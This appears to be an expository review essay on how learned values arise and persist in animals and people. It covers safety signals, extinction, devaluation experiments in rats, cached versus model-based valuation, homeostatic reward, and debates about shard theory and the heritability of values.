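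Animals are less likely to make an avoidance response after a safety signal appears. Robert Rescorla and Vincent LoLordo taught dogs to avoid shock by jumping a barrier, and the dogs jumped less when they heard a tone that had been paired with the absence of shock. Rats also prefer a compartment where a light comes before each unavoidable shock to one where shocks come without warning, perhaps because the light's absence signals safety and lets them relax.

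A safety signal that follows an action can reward that action. In *Safety signals as instrumental reinforcers during free-operant avoidance*, rats pressed a lever to avoid shock, and each press also produced a safety signal. The researchers made the signal more attractive to some of the rats by pairing it with morphine. When presses no longer produced the signal, these rats pressed no more than the others, but they pressed more once it returned. The signal seems to have strengthened pressing as a habit, because rats that were pressing to get the signal should have pressed more even before it returned.

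People can carry their safety signals with them. Krypotos and colleagues give the example of someone who fears having a panic attack on a plane and flies only with anxiety medication in their pocket. The pills make the flight bearable, but when no attack comes, the passenger can credit the pills and still believe flying without them is dangerous.

### How avoidance protects a false belief

The dogs had the same problem as the passenger. A dog that jumps gets no shock whether the shock is on or off, so hundreds of safe jumps give it no evidence of whether the shock is on.

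Avoidance can preserve a mistaken fear even in someone who weighs risks and benefits sensibly. Suppose a woman enjoys visiting a friend, and each visit is worth 1 to her. The friend has a dog, and a bite would be worth −10. She thinks the chance of a bite is 30% per visit, but it is really 1%.

- By her own estimate, a visit is worth 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2, so she stays at home.
- In fact, a visit is worth 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.9, which is what she loses each time.

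If she did go, and each calm visit lowered her estimate by a fifth, it would fall to 24%, 19%, 15%, 12% and then just under 10%. After those five visits she would be glad to go, because another visit would seem worth more than 0, but she won't make the first one.

Pessimism about one's own behaviour can make a fear spread further. Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) modelled an agent that doubts it will avoid danger later. Suppose the dog lives at the end of a street with three corners, and the woman can turn back at each one. If she trusts herself to turn back at the last corner, the danger gives her no reason to avoid the street. If she thinks she has only an even chance of turning back at each corner, the last one is worth −5, the middle one −2.5 and the first −1.25. Her false belief about her own behaviour makes the whole street unpleasant, even though she has no false beliefs about the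 dog.

Some bias towards caution is still useful, because a learner that tries everything may get badly hurt. In *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, Mahajan et al. simulated agents whose fear pulled them away from possible harm. The agents did best when this pull weakened as their surroundings became more predictable. The same flexible model best explained people's choices and reaction times in a virtual-reality task with mild shocks. But the flexibility helps only if the agent gets enough experience to become less uncertain, and someone who always stays away doesn't get that experience.

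Exposure with response prevention gives patients the experience they miss by avoiding what they fear. They face the feared thing and can't escape or use a safety behaviour. Under two-factor theory, patients should stay until the fear drops, because leaving while afraid would reward escape. But according to Krypotos and colleagues, patients improved about equally whether their fear was high or low at the end of a session. Finding out that nothing bad happens may matter more than feeling calm by the end.

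### Why old fears come back

In the Rescorla–Wagner formula, extinction is unlearning. A signal worth −1 that keeps appearing without harm returns to 0, erasing the fear. But Mark Bouton, who has studied extinction since the 1970s, argues that most of the original learning survives. In his account, the animal learns that the signal is harmless here and now, and this new memory competes with the old one.

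The best evidence is that a fear can return even when the signal has not been paired with the harm again. Suppose a dog bites a boy in a park and he becomes afraid of dogs, then loses his fear after many calm sessions with dogs at a clinic.

| Name | What brings the fear back | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal | A change of place | He meets a dog in the park |
| Reinstatement | A fresh experience of the harm, without the signal | He gets a painful injury at the clinic, and the dogs there frighten him again |
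| Spontaneous recovery | Time | He returns to the clinic after several months away |

Rigoli uses "reinstatement" for the return of a response in a new place, which most researchers call renewal. He also mentions the idea that spontaneous recovery is a kind of renewal in which the time changes instead of the place.

These effects are well established for reactions such as freezing. It is less clear whether they also apply to what an animal will work for or avoid, and Rigoli calls this an open question for acquired rewards and punishments. For example, a rat in a new box might freeze at an old signal but not press a lever to turn the signal off.

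A surviving fear memory also helps explain why people relapse after successful exposure therapy, and why researchers are trying to strengthen what patients learn in it. Keller et al. (2022), in *Rewarded extinction increases amygdalar connectivity*, tested people in a brain scanner over several days. Adding something pleasant during extinction reduced the return of fear in the short term and made the brain's record of extinction more stable for at least a month. The month-long result concerns brain activity, which is weaker evidence of lasting benefit than a month without fear would be.

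### Flinching from a thought

A person can avoid a thought as well as a place. In 2010 a blogger called Roko described this as an "ugh field", an idea that Alignment Forum's *Aversion* also covers. Suppose someone gets several fines for answering official letters late. At first only the fine is unpleasant. Then opening a letter becomes unpleasant, then seeing the envelope, and finally even thinking about bills. The unpleasantness moves backward as in the juice example, with a punishment in place of the juice. The person flinches from the thought, feels some relief, and never gets as far as planning to pay, and the next fine makes the problem worse.

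Experiments support both mechanisms behind the idea of an ugh field, in which fear passes to earlier signals and relief rewards avoidance. But the original post offered no experiment, and readers replied with personal stories, opinions and advice. People with post-traumatic stress disorder do try to avoid painful memories, but they usually know what they are avoiding, whereas an ugh field is supposed to work before the person notices.

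The closest test may be a 2012 planning experiment by Quentin Huys and colleagues. People had to find the sequence of moves that would earn the most money. They tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it included a large loss, even when later gains would have more than made up for it. This suggests that an unpleasant prospect can stop people from thinking something through, even when they would benefit from continuing. But the losses were part of the puzzle, so the experiment doesn't show that past punishment can make a whole topic hard to think about.

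Someone might also leave a bill unopened simply because dealing with it takes effort today while the fine comes next month. A person who steeply discounts future penalties would avoid bills even without a learned fear of thinking about them. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could punish people for mistakes on one topic but not on another, then remove all further effort and punishment from dealing with either. If people still thought less about the punished topic, discounting couldn't explain it.

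## Does a learned value survive when its primary reward loses its worth?

A fear can outlast the danger that caused it, and John Stuart Mill thought a desire could also outlast the reason for it. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he pointed out that money is worth only what it will buy, yet many people come to want it for itself, and some would rather own it than spend it.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that persist after the reward they came from stops mattering. One of his examples was a sailor who came to love the sea because it earned him a living. The sailor later became a rich banker with no practical use for the sea, but he still longed for it.

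Stories like these can't show that the original reward has stopped mattering. The miser's money could still buy things if he needed them, and the banker may miss his old shipmates. A devaluation test gives clearer evidence, because experimenters make the reward worthless after learning and then check whether behaviour changes at once. For example, if they want to know whether a child who has gone off sweets still wants to visit the sweet shop, she must not get any sweets there during the test, or she could learn from the visit itself that the shop leads to something nasty.

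### Signals that outlast their food

Parkinson and colleagues ran this kind of test in 2005, in an experiment that Rigoli treats as central:

1. Rats learned that a signal came before a sugar solution.
2. The researchers paired the sugar with illness.
3. The rats could then press a lever that produced the signal but no sugar.

The rats still pressed for the signal after the sugar had lost its worth. They would have had little reason to if they had wanted the signal only as a way to get sugar, so Rigoli concludes that the signal had become valuable in itself.

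In Robert Rescorla's 1980 experiment on second-order conditioning, a visual cue came before food, and a tone came before the visual cue. When he made the food worthless, the animals stopped responding to the visual cue but kept responding to the tone.

The visual cue seems to have lost its value, while the signal in Parkinson's experiment kept at least some. Rigoli argues that a signal paired directly with food is valued partly as a means to the food and partly for its own sake. The two experiments also measured different behaviour, which may help explain the different results. An animal has no reason to get ready for food it no longer wants, but it might still like seeing the signal.

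Rigoli thinks the tone's value had become fully independent of the food. The tone may instead have triggered a response automatically, without the animal valuing it. To find out, someone would have to test whether animals work to hear such a tone after the food has lost its worth, and Rigoli notes that nobody has done so.

The fear experiment by Rizley and Rescorla (1972) has a similar gap. Fear of the second signal persisted after fear of the first was extinguished, so it evidently didn't depend on how frightening the first signal currently was. But the shock remained just as unpleasant, and some fear of the first signal may have survived extinction.

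The amount of practice probably matters too. Rats that have pressed a lever for food only a few times tend to stop when the food loses its worth, but after long training they often keep pressing. Rigoli suspects that signals also become more independent with longer training, though this is untested.

### Cached and model-based valuation

One of the two ways to work out what something is worth in reinforcement learning is to use a cached value, which is a stored estimate, such as a child's value of 0.9 for a sweet shop. The estimate contains no information about sweets, so if the child is put off sweets, it stays at 0.9 until she has a new experience with the shop.

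In model-based valuation, the child stores what leads to what. When she thinks of the shop, she remembers that it leads to sweets and values it by what sweets are worth to her now, so the shop loses its value if sweets are worth nothing to her.

In *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, Dayan and Berridge (2014) explain why a brain might use both cached values and a model. Cached values are available immediately, but an animal needs a lot of experience to learn them accurately. A model makes better use of limited experience, but searching through long chains of consequences takes a lot of computation.

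Parkinson's result fits a cached value, and the response to Rescorla's visual cue fits a value computed from a model. The two systems can also influence each other. Doody, Van Swieten and Manohar (2022), in *Model-based learning retrospectively updates model-free values*, asked people to rate an irrelevant feature they had seen while making a choice. How rewards changed these ratings depended on whether the choice should have been made, given how the task worked. So planning can apparently correct a cached value afterwards.

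### The salt experiment

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) found that a learned value could reverse without any new experience of the outcome. The researchers fitted 12 rats with tubes that squirted liquid into their mouths. One metal lever slid out of the wall before each squirt of water about three times as salty as seawater. A second lever appeared before each squirt of sugar solution, and a third predicted nothing. Pressing the levers had no effect on what the rats received.

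The rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall. After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected them with drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared without any salt.

The rats approached the salt lever on its first appearance, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the other two levers much as before, so the drugs hadn't simply made them more active. They didn't taste the salt again until later that day, and this time they showed signs of enjoying it. Once their salt levels had returned to normal, the lever attracted them less, although they hadn't tasted such strong salt since the test.

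A cached value can't explain this, because it would have been learned entirely from bad experiences. An ordinary model doesn't explain it either. The rat could remember that the lever led to salt, but it remembered intense salt only as disgusting. Dayan and Berridge conclude that the brain must combine the remembered taste with the body's current state to produce a value the animal has never experienced.

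The same thing happens with flavours. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes earlier experiments in which rats tasted salt mixed with a sour or bitter flavour. When the rats later became short of salt, they sought out the flavour even when it contained no salt.

Planning may not be necessary for such a quick change. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that the brain keeps a separate cached value for each kind of reward and weights it by current need:

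V = Σ mᵢ × Vᵢ

Vᵢ is the amount of reward type i that the animal expects, and mᵢ is the weight for how much it currently wants that type. If the lever predicts one unit of salt and the weight for salt is −1, the lever is worth −1. If the rat becomes short of salt and the weight changes to +1, the lever is immediately worth +1, without the rat having to imagine any consequences.

This would need less memory and computation than a full model. Millidge and colleagues found some support for the idea in recordings from dopamine neurons, some of which responded more to signals for food and others more to signals for juice. But the recordings covered only 19 neurons from one monkey. The idea also doesn't easily explain why animals stop responding to a signal after the food it predicts has made them ill, since they need food as much as they did before.

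### Rats that had to taste the food first

Bernard Balleine reported a different result in 1992. He trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then let some of them eat their fill. In a test where pressing produced no food, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats soon stopped. They apparently had to eat the food while full to learn that it was worth less to them in that state. Psychologists call this process incentive learning.

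*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (Steven Byrnes, 2024) describes a similar experiment by Balleine and Anthony Dickinson. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the researchers later tested the rats while thirsty, the rats showed no preference for the sugar-water lever. Other rats that had already drunk sugar water while thirsty strongly preferred that lever.

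Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the neuroscience of motivation, explains the immediate change in the salt-deprived rats by proposing that the brain makes two kinds of forecast. One is a general forecast of how good a plan is, which the animal learns from experience and which can reach far ahead. The other kind predicts specific bodily events, such as salt in the mouth, only a few seconds ahead. Innate circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem then treat an expected bodily event as good or bad, depending on what the body needs.

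In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds and the salt arrived as the lever withdrew. Seeing the lever could therefore trigger a forecast of salt, and the innate circuits made that forecast attractive. In Balleine's experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to the food tray and push open a flap. Byrnes thinks the food was too many steps away for pressing to trigger a bodily forecast, so the rats relied on a general forecast they had learned in a different state.

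Balleine's own data are some of the best evidence for this, because the same rats treated the lever and the flap differently when tested without food:

| Rats without incentive learning | Lever | Flap of the food tray |
|---|---|---|
| Trained hungry, tested full | Pressed often | Did not go in |
| Trained full, tested hungry | Pressed slowly | Went in often |

Pressing matched the old state and opening the flap matched the new one, even though both led to the same food. The smell of food could have affected behaviour at the flap. But according to Byrnes, a more systematic study in 1995 also found that incentive learning mattered only slightly for actions just before the food, and more for earlier ones.

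Dickinson had a similar experience on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, then drank too much wine and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he saw the fruit, and he gagged when he put some in his mouth.

Robinson and Berridge emphasise a different contrast, between a distinctive signal and an action. The salt lever was a signal that could itself become attractive, while Balleine's rats had to decide whether an action was worthwhile. The experiments differ in both respects, so they can't show which one matters. One useful test would be to lengthen the gap between the signal and the salt. If a salt-deprived rat still rushed to a lever that had always appeared a minute before the salt, the short time span of bodily forecasts couldn't be the whole explanation.

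Byrnes is also unsure about his reading of the salt experiment. Laboratory rats may sometimes be slightly short of salt while eating slightly salty food. If so, they could have learned the general rule before the experiment began. He thinks this is less likely but worth checking.

### Reward as a return to balance

In the salt experiment, the primary reward itself changed. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats had enough salt, a salty solution lowered their dopamine neurons' activity below its usual level. When they were short of salt, the same taste produced larger peaks in that activity than sugar had.

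Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, offer a formula for such changes. They assume that the body has an ideal level, or set point, for each thing it regulates, such as salt, water and temperature. "Drive" is a measure of how far the body is from its set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces drive:

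D(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

H is the body's current state, which consists of levels hᵢ with set points hᵢ*, and K is the change the outcome causes in that state. The numbers m and n determine how drive grows with distance from the set points. If both are 1 and salt is the only level considered, drive is the distance between the salt level and its set point.

Suppose the set point for salt is 50 and a rat's level is 44. A squirt that adds 4 units cuts the distance from 6 to 2, so its reward is 4. For a rat already at 50, the same squirt increases the distance from 0 to 4, so its reward is −4.

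With other choices of m and n, the formula also makes a dose more rewarding when the animal needs it more. Keramati and Gutkin prove that an agent that discounts the future and maximises this kind of reward also minimises its discounted distance from the set points, so seeking reward and keeping the body stable become the same task.

One proposal is that animals use taste to estimate an outcome's effect on the body, because food takes time to digest. In an experiment cited as support, thirsty birds learned to peck a key for water delivered to the mouth but not for water delivered straight to the stomach. Taste can't be the only source of reward, though, since mice in Ivan de Araujo's research came to prefer sugar even though they couldn't taste its sweetness.

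The formula makes a primary reward depend on the body's state, but a learned value may be slower to change. An agent with a cached value for the salt lever would avoid it until it had tasted salt in the new state. An agent that predicted the salt and recalculated its value with the formula would approach the lever at once. But by the same reasoning, Balleine's full rats should have stopped pressing before they tasted any food.

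### A new reward, or an old estimate?

Rigoli argues that a learned signal's cached value later enters the reward function, so the animal plans to get the signal as an end in itself. This goes further than saying that the signal has a cached value. He thinks seeking the signal for itself could make planning easier. For example, a person who seeks money for its own sake doesn't have to work out everything it might eventually buy.

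One objection is that a cached value can't be part of the reward function by definition, because it is an estimate of reward. Rigoli replies that this is too strict, because anyone who accepts that the reward function can be learned must allow cached values to enter it. That answers the objection, but we still need experimental evidence that cached values do enter the reward function.

Parkinson's result doesn't show this, because temporal-difference learning predicts the same result. Illness devalued the sugar but didn't change the signal's cached value, so a press that produced the signal still gave a positive prediction error.

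Evidence of planning would also not be enough to show that an agent's reward function had changed. An agent can look a few steps ahead and use a cached estimate for what comes after, as chess programs do when they evaluate a position before the game is over. Such an agent would plan how to reach the signal even if its reward function had never changed.

The two accounts differ more clearly in what should happen when the signal keeps appearing without any primary reward. Suppose it starts with a value of 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.3:

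| Appearances without primary reward | Worth if it is only an estimate | Worth if it has become a lasting reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.90 |

The evidence so far favours the view that a learned value is an estimate, because learned rewards lose their power through extinction. Rigoli suggests that their value might survive in other settings, as a fear can, but nobody has shown this. He could also say that experience changes the reward function back, but then his account would be much harder to distinguish from the view that a learned value is an ordinary estimate.

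A decisive experiment would present the signal without food hundreds of times, in several places and over several weeks, and then test whether animals would learn a new action to get it. If they learned as readily as at the start, the signal would be acting like a primary reward. If a weaker preference returned after each break and soon faded, that would suggest an old estimate of the signal's value was temporarily recovering. The experiment would also need a comparison group with a signal that had never preceded food.

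### Likings that people form by pairing

The closest human research is on evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because it appeared with something they already liked or disliked. In a typical experiment, people see a neutral face several times alongside a pleasant or unpleasant picture, then rate the face.

Wilhelm Hofmann and colleagues pooled 214 such studies in 2010 and found a moderate average effect of about half a standard deviation. The effect was larger in people who had noticed which things went together. It was smaller after the neutral item had appeared repeatedly on its own, so these likings weaken through extinction but often don't disappear.

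Psychologists had long suspected that likings resist extinction better than expectations do. Someone who no longer expects a shock after seeing a picture might still dislike the picture. But in 2015, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues found that extinction reduced people's stated likings, though not an indirect measure based on how quickly they responded to other words or pictures. Extinction may have changed what people reported more than how they felt.

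The human version of a devaluation test gives less support to Allport. In experiments that Eva Walther and colleagues published in 2009, participants came to like or dislike neutral faces after seeing them paired with other people's faces. The researchers then changed what participants thought of those other people. Ratings of the neutral faces moved in the same direction without any new pairing, so how much participants liked each neutral face still depended on what they thought of the person shown with it.

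Fear can change just as quickly. *Model-Free and Model-Based Learning in Human Fear Conditioning* reports that people startled and sweated more as soon as they heard that a strong shock would return, or had the electrode reattached, before they felt another shock. In two of the experiments, their reactions to the safe signal also rose, so part of the change was probably general alarm.

Most of these studies use faces and pictures that participants first saw only minutes earlier, whereas a miser has handled money for decades. Long training seems to make lever pressing in rats less dependent on the current worth of the reward. If it does the same for learned values, short experiments would underestimate how much of a miser's love of money could remain after he has no use for it.

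## Can human values be traced to a small set of primary rewards?

A miser probably loves money because it has bought him food and warmth all his life. The connection to food or warmth is less clear when people are loyal to a friend, or want to be honest even when lying would benefit them.

Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue what people want, have a practical reason to study this question. They can choose the reward a program learns from, but they want the program to care about things in the world. People are the clearest known example of learners whose inborn reward system leads to lasting concern for such things, including other people.

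Learning must supply most of the detail in human values, whatever the inborn part is, because there clearly isn't a separate gene for liking each river, song and neighbour. Steven Byrnes guesses that it would take thousands of lines of simplified computer code to describe the brain's innate reward circuits, and millions or billions to describe everything one adult likes. Nobody has measured either amount.

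### What does a reward leave behind?

Sotala proposes defining human values as concepts that abstract over situations in which a person has received rewards. In his account, the rewards lead people to value these concepts, and the situations that fit them, for their own sake. Suppose a girl's grandmother comforts her after a fall, a friend lends her a toy and a teacher helps her find her coat. The events differ, but she might form one concept, kindness, that covers all three, and she could then value a kind act even when it does not benefit her.

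Sotala gives the example of a DeepMind program that learned to play Atari games and grouped situations by their value. In Space Invaders, the program represented two screens as similar if they had similar value, even when they looked different. It also represented screens differently if they looked alike but differed in value.

Sotala thinks the brain stores at least part of a concept's value as a pleasant or unpleasant feeling attached to it. He cites a 1995 study in which teenagers' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. This is a correlation, so the behaviour may have caused the feelings, as when a teenager who already smokes comes to like images of smoking.

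He prefers feelings to choices as a guide to values because choices can mislead. In a task called "Less Is More", a child points to one of two trays of treats and gets the treats from the other. Three-year-olds often point to the tray with five treats and so receive two, although they understand the rule. Anyone who inferred their values from their choices alone would conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

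Sotala also uses emotions to explain how a few innate rewards could apply to an unlimited range of events. People feel sad about very different things when they judge that each involves a loss, so evolution could have made that judgment unpleasant without specifying everything people might lose. But a person can judge that she has lost something valuable only if she already values it. An innate dislike of loss could therefore spread and protect existing values, but something else has to create the first ones.

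Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, who proposed shard theory in 2022, think that a reward strengthens tendencies to act. A "shard" is a group of tendencies that similar rewards have strengthened, and it is most active in situations like the ones where those rewards occurred. Pope and Turner define a value as any context-dependent influence on decisions, so a weakness for doughnuts counts as one.

They describe how a shard grows using the juice example, in which the temporal-difference rule passed value back to the kitchen. A baby first learns a near-reflex to grab a juice pouch in front of her. Later, once she can keep track of things she can't see, she happens to turn round, sees a pouch and grabs it. The juice strengthens turning round whenever she thinks a pouch is behind her. When she is old enough to plan, the juice shard "bids" for plans that she expects to end in juice.

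Pope and Turner stress that the baby was thinking about juice when the reward came, not about the reward, so the reward strengthened tendencies to pursue juice. If someone later offered her an electrode that would stimulate her brain's reward system directly, the juice shard would influence her to refuse, because she would drink less juice with the electrode. This is how they explain why most people don't want such an electrode, even though it would presumably be very rewarding.

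Pope and Turner extend the same reasoning from juice to friendship. Turner notices that he is keener to make plans with his friends when he is already with them. Shard theory's explanation is that his friends were usually present when their company rewarded him, so his friendship shard is most active when they are around. Pope and Turner similarly suggest that people will ruin their shoes to save a child drowning in front of them, but rarely send the cost of the shoes to save a distant child, because the rewards that taught them to care about children came from face-to-face encounters.

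These explanations are plausible, but each has alternatives. Someone at the water's edge can also be much surer that their help will work, and plans are easier to make when everyone is in the room. Pope and Turner argue that their theory rules some things out. For example, it could not explain people becoming timid near tall sunflowers, because nothing in most people's past would have rewarded that. They also mention an experiment on pigeons whose results seem to contradict their account of why people stick with failing projects. Still, most of the support for shard theory comes from explaining behaviour that was already familiar.

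A shard is also hard to distinguish from a cached value. Turner says that shards usually don't predict reward at all, and are just what past rewards have left behind. But either a shard or a cached value can keep someone reaching for cake after an operation has changed how it tastes to them, and both would fade after the cake had disappointed them enough times.

### How can an inborn circuit make someone want a cake?

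Genes can build a circuit that responds to sugar because the nerves from the tongue run to roughly the same place in everyone's brain. They can't build one for an idea that people learn, such as death, which is Pope and Turner's example. A child forms this idea years after birth, in brain cells that probably differ from one person to the next, so genes can't specify a connection from those cells to a fear circuit.

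Byrnes describes how the brain might get around this problem in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, where he divides the brain into two parts. The Learning Subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, produces useless output at first and improves with experience. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains circuits that genes have largely fixed, and it sends the Learning Subsystem rewards and other training signals.

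Each part processes the senses in its own way. A dark shape expanding overhead often means a bird is diving at a mouse, and the mouse's brainstem detects the shape and makes the mouse run. The visual cortex might learn to recognise the same shape, but genes couldn't connect the cells that recognise it to running in advance, since they can't specify which cells those will be.

Byrnes calls primary rewards and punishments "innate drives". His list includes hunger and pain, but also the social drives behind love, guilt, loyalty and a sense of fairness. He means that some inborn circuit, which nobody has yet identified, helps make fair treatment feel good, not that the brainstem understands fairness.

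His worked example is his own wish for a slice of prinsesstårta, a Swedish layer cake:

1. Over the years, his cortex has built a model of the world by predicting what he will sense next. It already contains ideas such as cake, forks and himself, and building it did not depend on reward.
2. He takes his first bite, expecting the cake to be fairly good. The taste signals travel to both the cortex and the brainstem.
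3. Innate circuits in the brainstem respond with saliva, hormones and a strong signal that what is happening is good.
4. A set of predictors in the Learning Subsystem had forecast a milder reaction, so the brainstem's response corrects them. These predictors can use whatever he is thinking as a clue, and they learn that the thought of himself eating prinsesstårta goes with a very good reaction.
5. Two years later, the thought alone is enough to make the predictors forecast something good, and he finds it attractive.

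The fourth step solves the wiring problem. The brainstem only has to signal how good the bite was, so it doesn't need to locate the idea of cake. The predictors learn from experience which thoughts come before a positive signal.

In Byrnes's account, an idle thought about cake feels slightly good, a workable plan to get some feels better, and deciding to carry out the plan feels better again, because each tends to come shortly before the next. The brain keeps a thought that seems better than the last one and drops one that seems worse, so someone who wants cake tends to move from daydreaming to ringing the bakery.

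A reader pointed out a problem with an earlier version of this step. Vividly imagining the cake brings it to mind more strongly than looking for a cash machine to get money for eggs, but looking for the cash machine is more likely to lead to cake. Byrnes accepted the criticism and rewrote that part in January 2026. He now says only that some signal in the cortex must distinguish real plans from fantasies, and that the predictors learn to use it early in life. His account therefore explains why he wants the cake in more detail than how he gets it.

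He chose cake as an example because the inborn part is simple. He sometimes feels like doing a silly dance in front of a mirror, and says nobody knows which innate circuits cause that urge.

Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, list the origin of the reward function as one of the open problems for reinforcement learning as a theory of how animals behave in natural environments. They review theories in which animals track their current and desired internal states, as in Keramati and Gutkin's formula for salt. The desired state is easy to specify for salt or water, but much harder for friendship.

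### Do people discover their values or change them?

John Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2024 that people reason as though they had a fixed set of values to discover, and treat rewards as evidence of what those values are. On this view, someone who leaves a career in law and says, "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I didn't," is correcting a mistaken belief.

Their example is eating escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time:

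- The dish tastes good, so the diner concludes that escamoles are worth eating.
- Someone says that they are ant larvae. The diner feels disgusted and thinks less of them.
- Someone else says that they are very healthy. The diner already values health, so escamoles go up again, although this news brought no reward of its own.
- The diner then reflects that people may have an inborn disgust at putting insects in their mouths. If that caused the disgust, it says little about what the diner really values, so the diner partly discounts it.

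The last step follows the ordinary rules of probability. Suppose the diner thinks there is a 30% chance that eating larvae goes against their values, and a 50% chance that they have the inborn disgust. Either would make them feel sick, and nothing else would. The chance of feeling sick is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. Once the diner feels sick, the chance that eating larvae goes against their values rises to 0.30 / 0.65, or about 46%. If the diner then learns for certain that they have the inborn disgust, it falls back to 30%, because the disgust already explains the sickness.

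A person who treats rewards as evidence can decide that some of them are misleading and reject them. Sotala's definition and shard theory leave out this possibility. In the Rescorla–Wagner formula, a bad taste lowers a food's value whatever the person thinks of their reaction to it.

It is hard to tell which rewards are misleading. When someone with flu stops enjoying singing, they could say that illness has hidden how much they value it, or that they only value singing when they are well. Both descriptions fit every reward they have ever received, so more rewards can't settle which is right. People also disagree about whether they would enter a machine that gave them a perfect but illusory life. Some regard the pleasure it offers as a false signal, and others as exactly what they want.

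Some critics prefer to say that values change. If a woman tries escamoles and likes them, she has learned what they taste like, and it seems odd to insist that she had valued them all along. Wentworth replies by comparing rewards to a television that shows a computer-generated apple. The apple exists only on the screen, but viewers can still learn about it and can tell a change in the apple from a fault in the television. The comparison works when the pattern of rewards is steady, but it doesn't help with the singer, because nobody can say whether her flu is a change in her values or a fault in her rewards.

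de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, asks what the reward function corresponds to in people, if anything, and describes two opposing demands on the answer. One is that reward must supply the signals an agent learns from, which calls for something fairly simple. If rewards are also evidence of a person's values, though, they have to carry information about things as complicated as a career in law. Byrnes's division of the brain shows one way to meet both demands, since a simple signal can train predictors that respond to complicated thoughts.

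### The argument from heritability

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, objects that shard theory treats the newborn mind as too much of a blank slate. If experience builds nearly all values from a few crude rewards that everyone shares, he argues, genetic differences between people should have little effect on their values. But twin studies have found that genetic differences do affect values, including political, religious and moral attitudes. Miller cites a 2015 analysis of 2,748 papers, which covered 17,804 traits of all kinds and more than 14 million pairs of twins. It found an average heritability of 0.49.

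Heritability is the share of the differences between people that comes from differences in their genes:

h² = V_G / V_P

Heritability is V_G/V_P, where V_P is how much a trait varies in a particular population and V_G is how much of that variation is due to genetic differences. Suppose researchers score how much people value tradition. If genetic differences contribute 4 units of variation and everything else contributes another 4, heritability is 4/8, or 0.5. If schools and television then become so uniform that everything else contributes only 1 unit, heritability rises to 4/5, or 0.8, although nobody's genes have changed.

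A heritability of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half of a person's love of tradition is inborn. For example, genes make people grow two feet, but the heritability of the number of feet is close to 0, because most people with fewer than two lost a foot through an accident or illness. Heritability also doesn't show how genes affect a trait. They might produce a liking for tradition directly, or they might make someone slightly more anxious in unfamiliar situations, so that familiar customs are more rewarding for that person than for others.

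Pope's reply depends on this last point. He says that shard theory is about how genes affect values, and he roughly guesses that genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. Turner gives the example of mathematical ability, which is heritable even though evolution can hardly have built in algebra. Genes could instead affect how quickly certain brain areas learn, or how those areas are connected at the start.

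Miller also argues that heritability should fall as people grow up if experience gradually takes over from genes, but that it often rises. One review put the heritability of intelligence at about 20% in infancy and 80% in adulthood. Byrnes finds a rise unsurprising. A child whose innate drives would make authoritarian ideas appealing may never hear any at home, but an adult has had decades to come across the ideas and ways of life that suit her. Some innate drives also change with age, as sex drive does at puberty.

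These replies seem to show that heritable values are compatible with learning from reward. But heritability gives the theory little support, since Pope says the theory doesn't predict any particular heritability figure. The twin studies do count against the idea that everyone starts with the same rewards at the same strengths.

Miller also reports that growing up in the same family usually makes people's traits only slightly more alike, once researchers allow for shared genes. This result is harder to reconcile with a simple account of learning from reward. Parents control many of a young child's rewards, so if those rewards strongly shaped adult values, one might expect siblings to end up with similar values. But parents may reward each child differently, or the rewards that matter most may come from friends. The variation that neither genes nor shared upbringing explains also includes measurement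 error, so not all of it is evidence of personal experience.

Miller also thinks the argument about death is wrong. He says genes can build a heart without access to a finished one, because natural selection keeps whatever genetic changes happen to make hearts work better. Pope answers that building a heart doesn't require locating one particular idea among the thousands a person has learned. Selection can favour people who fear death, but some physical process still has to connect the fear to the idea of death.

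Pope's answer leaves open how many such specialised processes exist. Evolutionary psychologists expect many, including ones for choosing mates and recognising relatives. When a reader asked how shard theory explains romantic jealousy, Turner said he didn't know. He speculated that people might learn it from their culture, or from bad experiences of losing someone's attention.

### The same rewards, different values

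Even a complete list of someone's rewards might not determine their values. Aronowitz argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that people's values also lie in how they divide up the possibilities they face. In reinforcement learning, this division is called a state space. An agent attaches value to states, so it can't value one situation over another if it represents both as the same state.

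For example, two children might have the same four afternoons and enjoy them equally, but one thinks of each afternoon in terms of who was there, and the other in terms of whether she shared her toys.

| Afternoon | Reward |
|---|---|
| Shared toys with a cousin | 1.0 |
| Shared toys with a stranger | 0.6 |
| Kept toys from a cousin | 0.4 |
| Kept toys from a stranger | 0.0 |

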